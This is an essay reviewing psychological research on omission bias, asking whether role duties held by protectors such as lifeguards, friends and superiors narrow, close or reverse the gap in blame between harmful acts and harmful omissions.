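# Blame for protectors who fail to act: role duties and omission bias

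## Omission bias and what an assigned duty could change

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm that someone lets happen less severely than equal harm that someone causes by acting. Psychologists have studied it since about 1990, mostly with short stories whose characters have no special duty to prevent the harm. It is less clear how far the bias extends to judgments of people who do have such a duty, such as lifeguards, parents, safety officers and people assigned to watch a machine and stop it when it goes wrong.

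Suppose a swimmer is drowning near the beach. A stranger on the sand and the lifeguard on duty both see her and could both reach her, but neither acts, and she drowns. Most people will presumably blame the lifeguard more than the stranger. They would also blame the stranger far more if he had held her head under the water than if he had only stood by. The harder question is whether they would distinguish as sharply between a lifeguard who drowns a swimmer and one who watches a swimmer drown. The difference in blame might be smaller for the lifeguard, or there might be none. Conceivably, people might even judge the watching to be worse.

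### Acts, omissions and duties

A *commission* is causing harm by doing something. An *omission* is not doing something that would have prevented harm. Whether something is an omission therefore depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. If no rescue could have worked, a lifeguard's staying on the sand was not an omission in this sense. Babcock (2025), in the law review article *Cabining Criminal Omission Liability*, adds that only beings capable of acting intentionally can omit anything, and that the criminal law counts a failure to act only if the person was physically capable of the act. Omissions need not be deliberate, though. In Babcock's example, a lifeguard fails to rescue a drowning beachgoer, perhaps out of malevolence or because a volleyball game has distracted him.

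*Omission bias* is judging a harmful omission less severely than an equally harmful commission with the same intention and outcome. The right comparison for a murderer is therefore a lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown out of malice. If people judge a distracted lifeguard less severely than a murderer, they may just be responding to the lifeguard's lack of malice.

This definition counts a great many things as omissions. Babcock points out that a stranger might well not have starved if someone had donated to a soup kitchen, and that the law needs duties to pick out the few omissions it will punish. In some languages, the word itself is narrower. According to Willemsen (2018), in *Omissions and expectation*, speakers of German, French, Italian and Polish call it an omission when a friend does not come, but regard anyone else's not coming as "just a mere nothing". The wide English sense suits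 this question better because, in the narrow sense, the stranger on the beach might not have omitted anything, and there would be nothing to compare.

A *role duty* is an obligation that someone has because of a position, a relationship or an assigned task, and a *protector* is a person or system with a role duty to prevent a certain kind of harm. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), drawing on earlier work by Hamilton and Sanders, describe a social role as a set of norms specific to that role, so that the same behaviour can be judged differently depending on who performs it. Most people think strangers have duties too. Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, told participants about a man relaxing in a secluded park who sees a small girl fall into a pond and is able to save her. Of the participants asked about moral obligation, 83% said he had one, compared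 with 39% of those asked about legal obligation. The first group then rated his blame for her death at an average of 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The stranger and the lifeguard thus both have duties, but the duties differ in how strong and specific they are.

"Severely" also needs care, because people make several kinds of judgment about a harmful event. Malle (2021) separates them in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field. A judgment of *wrongness* marks an intentional action as a breach of a moral norm. *Blame* falls on the person, comes in degrees and takes more into account: whether the person caused the outcome and meant to, what reasons they had, and, if the harm was unintended, whether they could and should have prevented it. A judgment of *causation* concerns only the link between conduct and outcome, and *punishment* concerns what to do to the offender. One of these judgments can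 change without the others. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, conclude from the research that judgments of wrongness depend mostly on what the agent wanted and believed, while outcomes weigh more heavily in blame and punishment. A failed attempt to hurt someone can therefore seem as wrong as a successful one. But Malle also cites a study in which ratings of "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" were nearly alike. "Responsibility" is the least clear of these words, since it can mean having caused something, having an obligation, or deserving blame, and Malle notes that recent moral psychology has almost entirely stopped using it as a measure.

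In Malle's account of blame, a role duty would affect whether people think someone *should* have prevented the harm, but not whether they think the person *could* have. People can ascribe a duty to someone and still assign little blame for failing to fulfil it. In another of Buckwalter and Turri's stories, a lifeguard named Jessica saves one of two drowning swimmers and cannot physically reach the other. Of 41 participants, 93% said that she had a duty to rescue both and was unable to, yet their average rating of her blame was 1.83 out of 7.

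### The tennis player and the eyewitness

The classic demonstration of omission bias is the first experiment in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991). The researchers recruited 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania, paid them by the hour so that they would take their time, and asked them to give written reasons for their ratings. Each participant judged both the act and the omission.

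In one story, John, a good club tennis player, faces the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the house dressing before Ivan chooses. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing, knowing that a warning would have changed the order. In a third, Ivan orders the Italian dressing and John persuades him to switch to the house dressing. In all three, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins. In three matching endings, the ruse fails and Ivan wins anyway.

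In the other story, Ellen sees a road accident that was plainly Lyle's fault. She knows Lyle and does not want him punished. She either tells the police that Peter, the innocent driver, failed to stop, or tells them nothing. The police charge Peter in some endings and Lyle in others.

Participants rated the morality of John and Ellen on a scale from 0 (not immoral) to −100 (as immoral as possible in the situation). In the tennis story, 37 of the 57 participants (65%) rated each omission less bad than either corresponding commission, and one did the opposite. In the eyewitness story, 39 (68%) did so, and nobody did the opposite. Among those who made a distinction, the difference averaged 27.6 points and ranged from 1 to 70. When asked to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit against John, 34 participants would have made him pay more for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet, 14 would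 have made him pay the same, and none would have made him pay more for keeping quiet.

Many participants who rated the omission less bad wrote that John or Ellen had played a smaller part in causing the outcome. Some said there was no duty to act; one wrote, "It isn't John's responsibility to warn Ivan about the Cayenne." Among those who saw no difference, some said there was a duty, as in "It's Ellen's duty to report the truth". So participants on both sides thought that duty mattered, but they disagreed about whether John and Ellen had any. John was Ivan's opponent and Ellen happened to be passing, so neither held a post that settled the question.

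In a later experiment in the same paper, Spranca and colleagues gave participants a list of possible reasons for treating an omission differently in a similar accident story. One reason was that the police, not the silent witness, were responsible for charging the right driver. Nine of the 20 participants whose answers they analysed agreed that this made the omission less bad. Only one thought it mattered whether a second witness had also kept quiet. An official whose role covers the harm seems to reduce the blame for a bystander's omission in a way that another bystander does not. The experiment did not establish how participants would judge the official's own silence. In a footnote, Spranca and colleagues speculated that the intuition that acting is better than not acting, which a few of their participants expressed, might predominate in situations where people expect some action. A beach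 with a lifeguard on duty is one such situation.

A follow-up with 36 participants tested whether the gap arose because people suspected John of meaning more harm when he spoke up. In this version, John was about to recommend the dressing when Ivan ordered it himself. Thirty-three participants judged John's intention the same either way. Ten of these still called the recommendation more immoral, and none called the silence more immoral. That is a real effect, but a far smaller share than 65%. Spranca and colleagues attribute the drop to several changes in the method, and making the intentions equal may well have been one of the changes that mattered.

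Spranca and colleagues chose the word "bias" because they agreed with philosophers such as Jonathan Bennett and Peter Singer that the difference between act and omission is not morally relevant in itself when intention and outcome are the same. Other philosophers disagree, and Spranca and colleagues conceded that people might judge better on the whole by sticking to the distinction. The term is a convenient name for the pattern whether or not the pattern is a mistake.

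Critics also suggested that people may distinguish acts from omissions only when an experimenter presents them side by side. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, tested this with the same two stories in a between-subject design, where each participant reads only one ending of a story. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan and recruited 313 Americans online, who had to pass comprehension questions before giving ratings.

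Participants who read about the act still rated it more immoral than others rated the omission, with a *d* of 0.45 for the tennis story and 0.47 for the eyewitness story. (*d* is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.45 puts about two thirds of the people who read about the act above the average of those who read about the omission.) For what Jamison and colleagues call responsibility, *d* was 0.53 and 0.40, but they measured it as the dollars a jury should award the victim, which is closer to a penalty than to blame. The page for *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* in FORRT's atlas, a public catalogue of replication attempts, lists this as the only replication on record and marks it successful.

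Participants judged these omissions to be far from innocent. On a scale reversed to run from 0 to 100, with higher scores for worse conduct, the act averaged about 78 and the silence about 64 in the endings where John's ruse works. In the eyewitness story, the act averaged 80 and the omission 73 when the police fined innocent Peter, and 75 and 57 when they fined Lyle.

The between-subject design has a drawback that Spranca and colleagues had foreseen. Participants in the replication thought that John and Ellen intended the effect more when they acted than when they kept quiet (*d* of 0.28 and 0.58), even though the stories give them the same thoughts in both versions. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a difference in perceived intention, which the strict definition of omission bias rules out. The same problem could arise with protectors, but there it might make inaction seem more intended.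 People can easily put a stranger's inaction down to fear or confusion, but they may suspect a worse motive when a trained lifeguard sits and watches.

*Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment, norms, and judged causality* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) reviews three common explanations of the asymmetry. One is intention. Another is that people see acts as causing outcomes more than omissions do. The third is that societies have more norms against doing things than against failing to do them, so a harmful act usually breaks a rule and a harmful omission often does not. An assigned duty bears most directly on the third explanation because it creates a rule against failing to act.

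### Narrowing, closing and reversal

The *act-omission gap* is blame for an act minus blame for the matching omission. A role duty could shrink the gap without removing it (*narrowing*), bring it to zero (*closing*), or make it negative, meaning that people blame the omission more than the act (*reversal*). The invented blame scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100, illustrate these three outcomes.

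| Invented case | Blame for the act | Blame for the omission | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Protector, gap narrows | 85 | 75 | 10 |
| Protector, gap closes | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Protector, gap reverses | 85 | 90 | −5 |

In each of the protector's rows, the omission draws far more blame than the stranger's 40, but duty has weakened omission bias only if the gap between blame for the act and blame for the omission has narrowed. If people gave the protector 95 for the act and 55 for the omission (these numbers are invented too), blame for the omission would be 15 points higher than for the stranger, but the gap would still be 40, as it was for the stranger. People may think worse of a lifeguard who harms swimmers, whether by acting or by failing to act. A study that compares only a passive lifeguard with a passive stranger cannot distinguish this general increase in blame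 from a narrower gap. Researchers need four scores, an act and an omission for each person, to test whether the gap is smaller for the lifeguard than for the stranger.

Comparing all four scores can still be misleading. If participants already give the stranger's killing 98 out of 100, the score for the protector's killing can barely go higher, while the score for the protector's omission can rise a lot. The gap will then shrink because of the scale's upper limit. Averages also hide differences between participants. About a third of Spranca and colleagues' participants drew no distinction between acts and omissions, so an average gap could narrow because more people stop making that distinction, while everyone else makes it as strongly as before.

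On one view, causing harm is worse than letting it happen, whoever does it, so a role duty increases blame for the omission, but the act is still blamed more. *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments in which participants judged harmful acts worse than equivalent omissions, and the difference was greater for roles that carried little responsibility.

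The rival view is that people respond to broken norms, and that acts seem worse than omissions only because the usual stories compare an act that breaks a firm rule with an omission that breaks a weaker one or none. Willemsen and Reuter (2016), in *Is there really an omission effect?*, report that the gap disappeared once the act and the omission broke equivalent norms, even when the agent foresaw and intended the harm.

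## The view that harmful acts stay worse, even for protectors

If causing harm is worse than letting it happen no matter who does it, a role duty should narrow the gap in blame between harmful acts and omissions but not close it, because a duty to prevent harm does not excuse causing it.

Protectors may be blamed more for doing harm than for allowing it because doing harm breaks more rules. A lifeguard who drowns a swimmer breaks both the rule against drowning people and the rule that lifeguards must rescue them, while one who watches a swimmer drown breaks only the rule about rescue. If blame grows with the number of rules broken, the killing stays worse however strict the duty to rescue becomes. The duty may even make the killing worse than one by a stranger, because it is also a betrayal. But people may not add up broken rules this way. They may see a death on a lifeguard's watch as one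 failure, however it happened, or they may already blame both lifeguards as much as they can blame anyone.

Baron (1996), in *Do no harm*, a chapter on business ethics, similarly describes ethical codes as holding people responsible for all the harm they cause by acting, but for only some of the harm they fail to prevent. Roles largely determine which harms a person must prevent. A patient expects her own doctor to look at her blood-test results before filing them, but she expects nothing of another doctor who happens to see them on a table. Her doctor agreed to be her doctor, so his failure is a kind of broken promise. Someone who takes on such a role must prevent more harms, but he is still responsible for all the harm he causes by acting.

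### Friends, strangers and superiors

Haidt and Baron ran three experiments on how roles affect the gap between judgments of harmful acts and omissions. Participants read stories about one person harming another and judged that person's morality both for an omission, such as intentionally withholding the truth, and for an equivalent act, such as lying. Some stories varied *solidarity*, or closeness, by making the two people friends or strangers, and others varied *hierarchy* by making one the other's superior or equal.

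Haidt and Baron took these terms from a 1981 paper by the social psychologist V. Lee Hamilton and the legal scholar Joseph Sanders. According to *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility* (Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar, 2018), that paper argued that people hold authorities more responsible than those of lower status. A later survey by Hamilton and Sanders, in *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace*, supports this. They gave random samples of residents of Washington, Moscow and Tokyo four stories about wrongdoing in organisations. They varied whether the wrongdoer was a subordinate or a mid-level authority, and whether he acted independently, obeyed an order or went along with colleagues. Respondents held him most responsible when he acted independently or had authority, and they excused authorities less than subordinates. So rank raises responsibility, but it remains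 unclear whether it does so more for omissions than for acts.

In one of Haidt and Baron's stories, which Baron retells in his chapter, someone selling a car knows of a potential problem and does not mention it. Participants judged this silence worse when the buyer was a friend than when the buyer was a stranger. When the seller lied about the problem, they judged the lie almost equally bad whoever the buyer was. Friendship therefore narrowed the gap between the omission and the act by making the omission seem worse, so participants were not just thinking worse of anyone who wrongs a friend.

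According to Willemsen and colleagues, participants who read about a superior's harmful action found it much more blameworthy than those who read the same story about an employee. If rank raised blame for the act that much, it would have had to raise blame for the omission even more to narrow the gap between them.

The published summaries of the three experiments contain no sample sizes or mean ratings, so they do not show how much of the gap between acts and omissions remained in the high-responsibility roles. The overall result does not show this either, because acts could be rated worse on average if the gap was large for strangers and equals but absent for friends and superiors.

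On his publications page, *Research and Publications by Jonathan Haidt*, Haidt writes that the difference between acts and omissions "goes away" when the role required the person to look out for the victim's interests, as with friends and bosses. The paper's abstract claims only that the gap was smaller in such roles. Both descriptions could fit the same data, since a small difference that fails a statistical test can be described as either a smaller gap or no gap, but they favour opposite sides of this debate. The abstract is safer to rely on because it makes the weaker claim, though it supports the finding that the gap shrinks much better than it supports the view that some gap remains.

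The abstract also offers an explanation that does not fit easily with a remaining gap between judgments of acts and omissions. Haidt and Baron suggest that in high-responsibility roles people judge more like consequentialists, who assess conduct by its results, and attend less to prohibitions. The friend ends up with the same faulty car whether the seller lied or kept quiet, so if everyone looked only at that result, they would judge the two sellers alike and there would be no gap.

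The average gap between acts and omissions can also shrink without disappearing if only some people stop making the distinction for protectors. In an invented example, 65 of 100 participants rate a stranger's harmful act 30 points worse than his omission, and the rest see no difference, so the average gap is 19.5 points. If only 20 of the 100 still make the distinction for a friend, the average falls to 6. It would then be misleading to say that people think a protector's act is slightly worse, because 80 participants would see no difference and 20 would still see a gap of 30 points.

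### Why some of the gap might remain

Baron attributes omission bias to people following a rule of thumb, "do no harm", even where it doesn't make sense. As a utilitarian, he thinks that acts and omissions with the same consequences are morally equal, but he allows that there is often a good reason to leave other people's problems alone. Societies and organisations rely on *lines of authority*, which determine who decides what. An employee who reports another division's problem to her own boss may help to solve it, but she also weakens the lines of authority for dealing with such problems. Staying out therefore has a benefit that partly offsets the harm it allows, while harmful acts usually have no such benefit.

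A lifeguard on duty doesn't overstep anyone's authority by diving in, because the decision to rescue is hers. On Baron's reasoning, then, a protector who fails to act lacks the best excuse for a harmful omission. If people still judge her omission less severely than a killing, they are probably applying the rule that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions out of habit.

It is hard to predict how many people would do so. Baron stresses that the rule competes with other rules and that its influence varies greatly from story to story. In unpublished data on someone who plans a crime with another person and then fails to prevent it, no participants showed omission bias, while over 90% did in a story where refusing to shoot one prisoner leads to the deaths of three others. A lifeguard on duty is presumably closer to the first case, since most people also accept a rule that one should do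 one's job. If Baron is right, fewer people should distinguish between act and omission when the passive person was on duty, but those who do might distinguish as sharply as they would for someone off duty.

Baron also describes an experiment he ran with Ilana Ritov in which participants imagined being protectors. They supposed that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. They then said how many vaccine deaths per 10,000 they would tolerate and still vaccinate. A vaccine that killed nine would still save one child in 10,000, but most participants gave an answer well below nine. The average among these participants was about five. Someone with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed six, and so accept four extra deaths per 10,000. The same pattern appeared when participants took the position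 of a policy maker deciding for large numbers of children. Some explained that they would be responsible for deaths from the vaccine but not, or not as much, for deaths from failing to vaccinate.

Few role duties are stronger than a parent's, so this is better evidence for a remainder than anything in the car story. But it addresses a different question, because the participants were deciding what they would do themselves, not blaming someone else, and nobody in the story meant any harm. A person might hesitate to vaccinate her own child and still condemn a parent who deliberately let a child die as harshly as one who killed. The reluctance also largely disappeared in a later study when Baron asked participants to consider what the people affected would want.

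Baron and Joan Miller found that people judged others' harmful acts to be worse than their harmful omissions, even where many recognised a duty to act. They asked students in the United States and India about someone who could save a patient by donating bone marrow. In one version, the potential donor's friend says nothing, knowing that the donor will donate only if the friend advises it. In another, the friend advises against donating, knowing that the donor will follow the advice. When asked to explain their answers, 62% of the Indian students and 21% of the Americans referred to the friend's positive responsibility to give advice. Both groups nevertheless judged the conduct worse when the friend advised against donating. However, the friend's duty was to the donor while the harm fell on the patient, whereas a lifeguard owes her duty to the person who drowns.

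A different explanation is that people do not see an omission as a decision. Kordes-de Vaal (1996), in *Intention and the omission bias*, reports three experiments in which participants read either the act or the omission version of several stories and rated the person's conduct, intention, causal role and responsibility. She did not ask them to justify their answers because she doubted that people can observe how they reach such judgments. Her results suggest that people see an omission as less of a cause and the outcome therefore as less intended, which may lead them to judge the omission less harshly. Participants in the replication by Jamison and colleagues also saw more intention in the act, which fits this account.

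Being on duty should make it harder to see inaction as a non-decision. A stranger on the beach may never have considered going into the water, but deciding when to go in is a large part of a lifeguard's job. If Kordes-de Vaal is right, people should rate the lifeguard's omission as more intentional, and the gap should narrow. Some gap should remain as long as people can imagine that she was distracted or froze. It should be smallest when the story makes clear that she saw the swimmer, understood the danger and chose to stay in her chair. Even then, people might think the sea, rather than the lifeguard, killed the swimmer, and on this account the death would still seem less intended.

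But perceived intention cannot be the whole explanation. Some participants in the follow-up by Spranca and colleagues thought the tennis player had the same intention in both endings of the story and still judged the act worse. A rule against doing harm explains their answers more easily.

DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission effect in moral cognition*, offer a third account, based on the risks of accusing someone. An accusation can seriously harm the accuser if nobody else supports it, so people should be cautious about condemning conduct that leaves little evidence. Omissions usually leave less evidence than acts. Wrongdoers who understand this have a reason to do harm by omission, since they can expect a milder response.

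Researchers used an online game with real money to test whether people use omissions in this way. One player, the owner, started with a dollar. Another player, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 cents or 90 cents of it. If time ran out, the taker received 85 cents, the owner got nothing and 15 cents were lost. Doing nothing therefore left both players worse off than taking 90 cents. In some games, a third player could then fine the taker up to 30 cents at no cost to themselves.

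When nobody could impose a fine, 28% of takers let the time run out, compared with 51% when the third player could. In a second experiment, which added the option of an equal split, the share rose from 21% to 49%. Takers who let the time run out were fined less, with an average fine of 14.4 cents in the first experiment, compared with 20.8 cents for those who took 90 cents. When takers could reach the same 85-cent outcome only by selecting it, the average fine for it was 29.9 cents, so the third players were not simply unconcerned about owners who lost everything.

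On a scale from 1 to 7 for wrongness, third players gave letting the time run out an average of 4.3 and taking 90 cents an average of 5.5. The owners' averages, however, were 4.4 and 4.6, which did not differ reliably. So even if bystanders distinguish between a protector's act and omission, the people she was supposed to protect might not.

DeScioli and colleagues found that the gap disappeared when physical evidence showed that someone had chosen the omission. In their stories, some people pressed a button to "opt out" of a rescue. The button plainly had no effect on the victim, but participants judged these people as harshly as those who had directly caused a death. A guard who presses "acknowledge" on an alarm panel and then stays in his chair leaves similar evidence, as does a lifeguard who looks straight at a struggling swimmer in front of a crowded beach. If this account is right,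 people will blame such protectors as much as if they had killed. They might blame a lifeguard alone on an empty beach less, because they could doubt what she saw, even though her duty is the same.

Only Baron's rule of thumb clearly implies that a protector who visibly and deliberately lets someone die will still be blamed less than one who kills. If the gap in blame depends on doubt about her decision or on missing evidence, it should be very small or absent here. A visible, deliberate omission by someone on duty therefore tests the view better than a story in which it is unclear whether the protector was paying attention.

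### Friendship and rank as stand-ins for duty

The main objection to relying on Haidt and Baron's experiments is that neither friendship nor rank is the same as a duty to prevent harm. A friend isn't appointed to make sure a car buyer learns about faults. Friendship does bring affection and an expectation of loyalty, either of which could make silence seem worse. A boss has power over subordinates but may have no particular duty to protect them from the harm described. Perhaps some of the gap in blame between acts and omissions remained only because neither role carries a clear duty to protect, as a lifeguard's does.

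An experiment by Willemsen and colleagues shows that rank can raise blame by itself. They told 209 people online about a manager and a technician who discuss a cheaper spare part. In the harmful versions, the part raises emissions and neither man cares about the environment. Either the manager or the technician decides to install it. When the technician decided, participants gave the two men similar ratings for causing the harm but blamed the manager more. The manager's blame was about the same whether or not he made the decision. Neither man's job was to protect the environment. A study that compares superiors with equals may therefore measure what people expect of those in charge as well as the effect of a duty to protect.

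A defender of the view can reply that friendship is a weak substitute for an explicit duty, which should make any narrowing of the gap between acts and omissions harder to detect. Finding it with friends therefore suggests that an explicit duty would narrow the gap further. This reply supports the claim that duty narrows the gap, but not the claim that some gap remains, since a strong enough duty might remove it entirely.

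A better defence of the remainder is that people don't treat silence like a lie even when there are good grounds for a duty to speak. Baron notes that the car seller knows about the fault and the buyer does not, so the seller can prevent the harm most easily. That is a reason to require him to speak up whoever the buyer is, yet participants were milder about his silence towards a stranger. The reluctance to vaccinate among people imagining themselves as parents also supports this argument, since a parent's duty is about as strong as a duty can be. However, the car case involves a reason for having a duty rather than an assigned duty, and the vaccine case involves a choice rather than a judgment of blame.

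There is still little research on these questions. *Social Role Expectations and Power Distance in Everyday Moral Blame Judgments* (2025), a handbook chapter, describes social roles as an understudied factor in moral judgment. In *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, a conference poster about their meta-analysis, Yeung, Yay and Feldman call for replications and extensions of Haidt and Baron's work with enough participants to give reliable answers. A replication would address the objection directly if it replaced the friend with someone explicitly assigned to prevent the harm and made clear that the omission was deliberate.

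## The view that equal duties bring equal blame

In the tennis story, John breaks a firm rule if he recommends the cayenne dressing, because nearly everyone accepts that people should not deliberately make others ill. If he keeps quiet while his rival orders dinner, he may break no rule. The story therefore varies both whether John acts and how firm a rule he breaks.

Willemsen and Reuter argue that earlier research on omission bias failed to separate the two. Their argument has six steps:

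1. How severely people judge harmful conduct depends on how firm a rule it breaks.
2. In the usual stories, the act breaks a firm rule, while the omission breaks a weaker rule or none.
3. The difference in ratings could therefore come from the rules alone.
4. To find out, researchers must give the act and the omission equivalent rules and keep the harm, the foresight and the intention the same.
5. When Willemsen and Reuter introduced equivalent rules, the gap disappeared.
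6. So people do not judge a harmful omission less severely just because it is an omission.

If this is right, a role duty should do more than narrow the gap in blame between causing harm and failing to prevent it. A firm rule requires lifeguards to rescue swimmers, but no such rule applies to a stranger on the beach. If the lifeguard's rule is as firm as the rule against drowning people, the gap should close.

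The second step is easy to accept. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) use the example of a littered beach in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*. One person drops the litter, but everyone who walks past could pick it up. Societies mostly forbid dropping litter but not walking past it, if only because enforcing a rule against one litterer takes fewer resources than enforcing one against a whole crowd. People disagree about the fifth and sixth steps.

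### Matching the rules

An invented example shows how the rules can be matched. Anna works in a laboratory where a fan protects a colleague from fumes that start at noon. In one version, the fan is running, the rule is to leave the switch alone, and Anna turns the fan off. In the other, the fan is off, the rule is to turn it on at noon, and Anna leaves it off. In both versions, she breaks one rule about the same switch, knowing that her colleague will fall ill and wanting that to happen, and the same harm follows.

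Willemsen and Reuter found no gap even when the agent foresaw and intended the harm, which is a harder test of this view than a case of forgetting. If Anna had forgotten about the colleague, participants would have little to judge except a broken workplace rule, so similar ratings for the two versions would be unsurprising. If she wants the colleague to fall ill, they might also apply the general rule against harming people, which seems to fit turning the fan off better than leaving it off.

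The result led Willemsen and Reuter to doubt two common explanations of the gap. The *overgeneralization hypothesis* resembles Baron's account of "do no harm" as a habit. Such a habit should persist when the workplace rules change, so it should have produced a gap. Under the *causal relevance hypothesis*, the gap arises because people believe that acts contribute more to outcomes than omissions do. Changing the rule does not change what the switch does, so this hypothesis also predicts a gap, unless the rule itself affects how people see the causes.

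Willemsen and Reuter conclude that the gap occurs only in complex moral situations and is not a basic moral disposition. The tennis story is clearly complex because participants have to decide for themselves what one competitor owes another. They can disagree about that even if they agree about acts and omissions. They have less to decide when there is a staff rule about a fan.

A lifeguard's case is less simple than Anna's, because a lifeguard who drowns a swimmer breaks both the ban on killing and her duty to rescue, while one who lets a swimmer drown breaks only the duty to rescue. People might therefore blame her more for killing even if Willemsen and Reuter are right about matched rules. Their view predicts equal blame only if people treat the duty to rescue as being as strict as the ban on killing and do not add up the rules she breaks.

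### The friend who does not come to the café

If rules matter as much as this view holds, they might affect judgment before anyone assigns blame, by determining which failures to act people notice. Willemsen's 2018 paper on expectations investigated this in four experiments on how people without philosophical training think about absences. In one example, Pierre misses a meeting with a friend at a café. Millions of other people do not come either, but only Pierre seems to have failed to come.

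Italian marks the difference with everyday verbs, as Willemsen's examples show. Saying that Barry omitted to water the plants (*ha omesso di annaffiare le piante*) implies that someone expected him to, while saying that Barack Obama did not water them (*non ha annaffiato le piante*) leaves that open. French and Polish have similar pairs.

English speakers may draw the distinction too, though less openly. Henne (2019), in *Omissions, Causation, and Modality*, considers a researcher who thanks nine members of an eleven-person laboratory. Someone who remarks on the "omission of two names" implies that those names should have been included. Nobody would say that the acknowledgements omit the names of strangers. Henne makes the same point with an imaginary sign that reads "Warning: fumes may not be present", which is alarming because it implies that fumes are normal there.

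This evidence supports the second step of the argument. If people barely see a passer-by's failure to help as conduct, then comparing it with a deliberate act biases them towards judging the act worse. But people expect a lifeguard, as a protector, to enter the water, so her staying in the chair is an omission in any of these languages.

But judging that someone omitted to do something is different from blaming them for it. People could agree that Pierre and a lifeguard both omitted to do something and still think that a lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown is less bad than one who drowns her. An expectation also need not rest on a duty. In another of Willemsen's examples, people expect Tom at a party because his wife said he was coming. His absence may surprise or worry them, but he need not have wronged anybody. Willemsen leaves it to further research whether such expectations work the same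 way as norm-based ones. The distinction could matter a good deal for protectors, since a guard who usually checks a door creates an expectation even if checking it is not his job.

### Red and green buttons

Handfield and colleagues tested the view with money instead of stories. Across four studies, 580 people played games in which some could take from another player, some could repair the loss, and others could punish either group. Taking and failing to repair combined to produce the same loss, so punishers judged the act and the omission for the same amount of harm to the same victim.

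In the main study, 210 people played in groups of five. At the start of each round, they received about 200 units of an experimental currency, each worth roughly nine US cents, and the computer randomly assigned them new roles. In one version of the game, a single player could press a red button to gain 40 units, which cost a victim 120. Two other players then decided separately whether to press green buttons. One press was enough to restore the victim's money, at a cost of 40 units, which the two shared if both pressed. The victim therefore lost money only after one harmful act and two harmful omissions. In a second version, the victim lost money only if two players pressed red and one did not press green. Every group played both versions.

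After someone pressed red, the remaining player, a bystander with nothing at stake, could propose fines of up to 30 units per person. The victim then accepted or rejected the proposal. The bystander and the victim together paid one unit for every three units of fine.

Players were not generous, on average pressing red on 68% of their opportunities and declining to press green on 61%. Another study put 138 people in groups of six, with two red and two green buttons. The victim lost money only if both red players pressed and neither green player did. The table shows whom bystanders proposed to fine in rounds where the victim lost money.

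| Version of the game | Only those who acted | Only those who omitted | Both | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One act, two omissions | 15% | 5% | 35% | 45% |
| Two acts, one omission | 11% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Two acts, two omissions | 28% | 5% | 33% | 34% |

Most bystanders who singled out one kind of conduct singled out acts. In the main study, Handfield and colleagues estimate that bystanders spent 1.1 units more on punishing an act than an omission, which made the fine about 3.4 units larger. In the study with two buttons of each kind, the average proposed punishment was higher for acts in all 23 groups, and the overall averages were 4.17 for acts and 1.17 for omissions.

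Saving money does not explain this preference. In the version with two acts and one omission, a group could have deterred the harm most cheaply by fining only the player who left green alone. Bystanders spent about half a unit less on a person who shared the act or omission with someone else, which is slightly closer to the cheapest approach, but they still punished acts more.

More surprisingly, bystanders often punished omissions. In every version, those who proposed any fine were more likely to fine both acts and omissions than acts alone. In the main study, 110 participants proposed at least one fine when they could have punished both, and 86 of them fined an omission at least once. Handfield and colleagues contrast this with Adam Smith's claim that nobody should be punished for a mere lack of kindness. The players with green buttons had taken nothing from anyone, and pressing the button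 would have cost them money.

The supplement to *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* describes two preliminary studies with similar results. With one red and one green button, players chose whether to fine the person who took the money, the person who did not restore it, or both. In one study, with 156 people, fining both was about as popular as fining only the taker. In the other, 76 people could coordinate more easily because one punisher made a proposal and the other responded, and fining both was the more popular rule in 17 of 18 groups. However, fining a second person cost nothing extra in these studies, and players chose their punishments before they knew their roles. Handfield and colleagues changed both features in the later studies, and bystanders still proposed fining acts and omissions more often than fining acts alone.

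### What the players thought was fair

The harsher fines for acts do not clearly count against Willemsen and Reuter, because their view predicts equal treatment only when people think equally firm rules apply, and many players did not think so. In the main study, participants rated how fair it would be to punish them for pressing red (the act) and for not pressing green (the omission). Of these participants, 51% thought it fairer to punish the act, 30% rated the two equally fair to punish, and 19% thought it fairer to punish the omission.

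These ratings were associated with how much people punished. Handfield and colleagues estimate that a person who saw the greatest possible difference in fairness would spend 2.6 units more on punishing an act than an omission. Someone who saw no difference would spend only 0.6 units more, a gap more than three quarters smaller, much as the equal-duty view would predict. It is unclear whether the remaining 0.6 reflects a real preference, because their analysis could not reliably distinguish it from zero.

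The link between fairness and punishment is only suggestive evidence. In the main study, it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. There was no reliable correlation in the study with two buttons of each kind, although 23 groups are too few to settle the matter. Some agreement is also to be expected because the fairness question is so similar to the decision about fines. Handfield and colleagues acknowledge that, because participants answered the question after playing, some may have adjusted their answers to justify what they had already done.

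The researchers also did not give anyone a duty. The green players could restore the victim's money but were not told that they should, so they resemble a capable stranger on the beach more than a lifeguard. Handfield and colleagues suggest that the game may still have created a role with some responsibility, which could explain why so many people punished omissions, since Haidt and Baron found that such roles reduce the gap. Researchers could test the effect of a duty more directly by telling some green players that restoring the money was their job and checking whether the gap in fines shrank.

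### How far the result reaches

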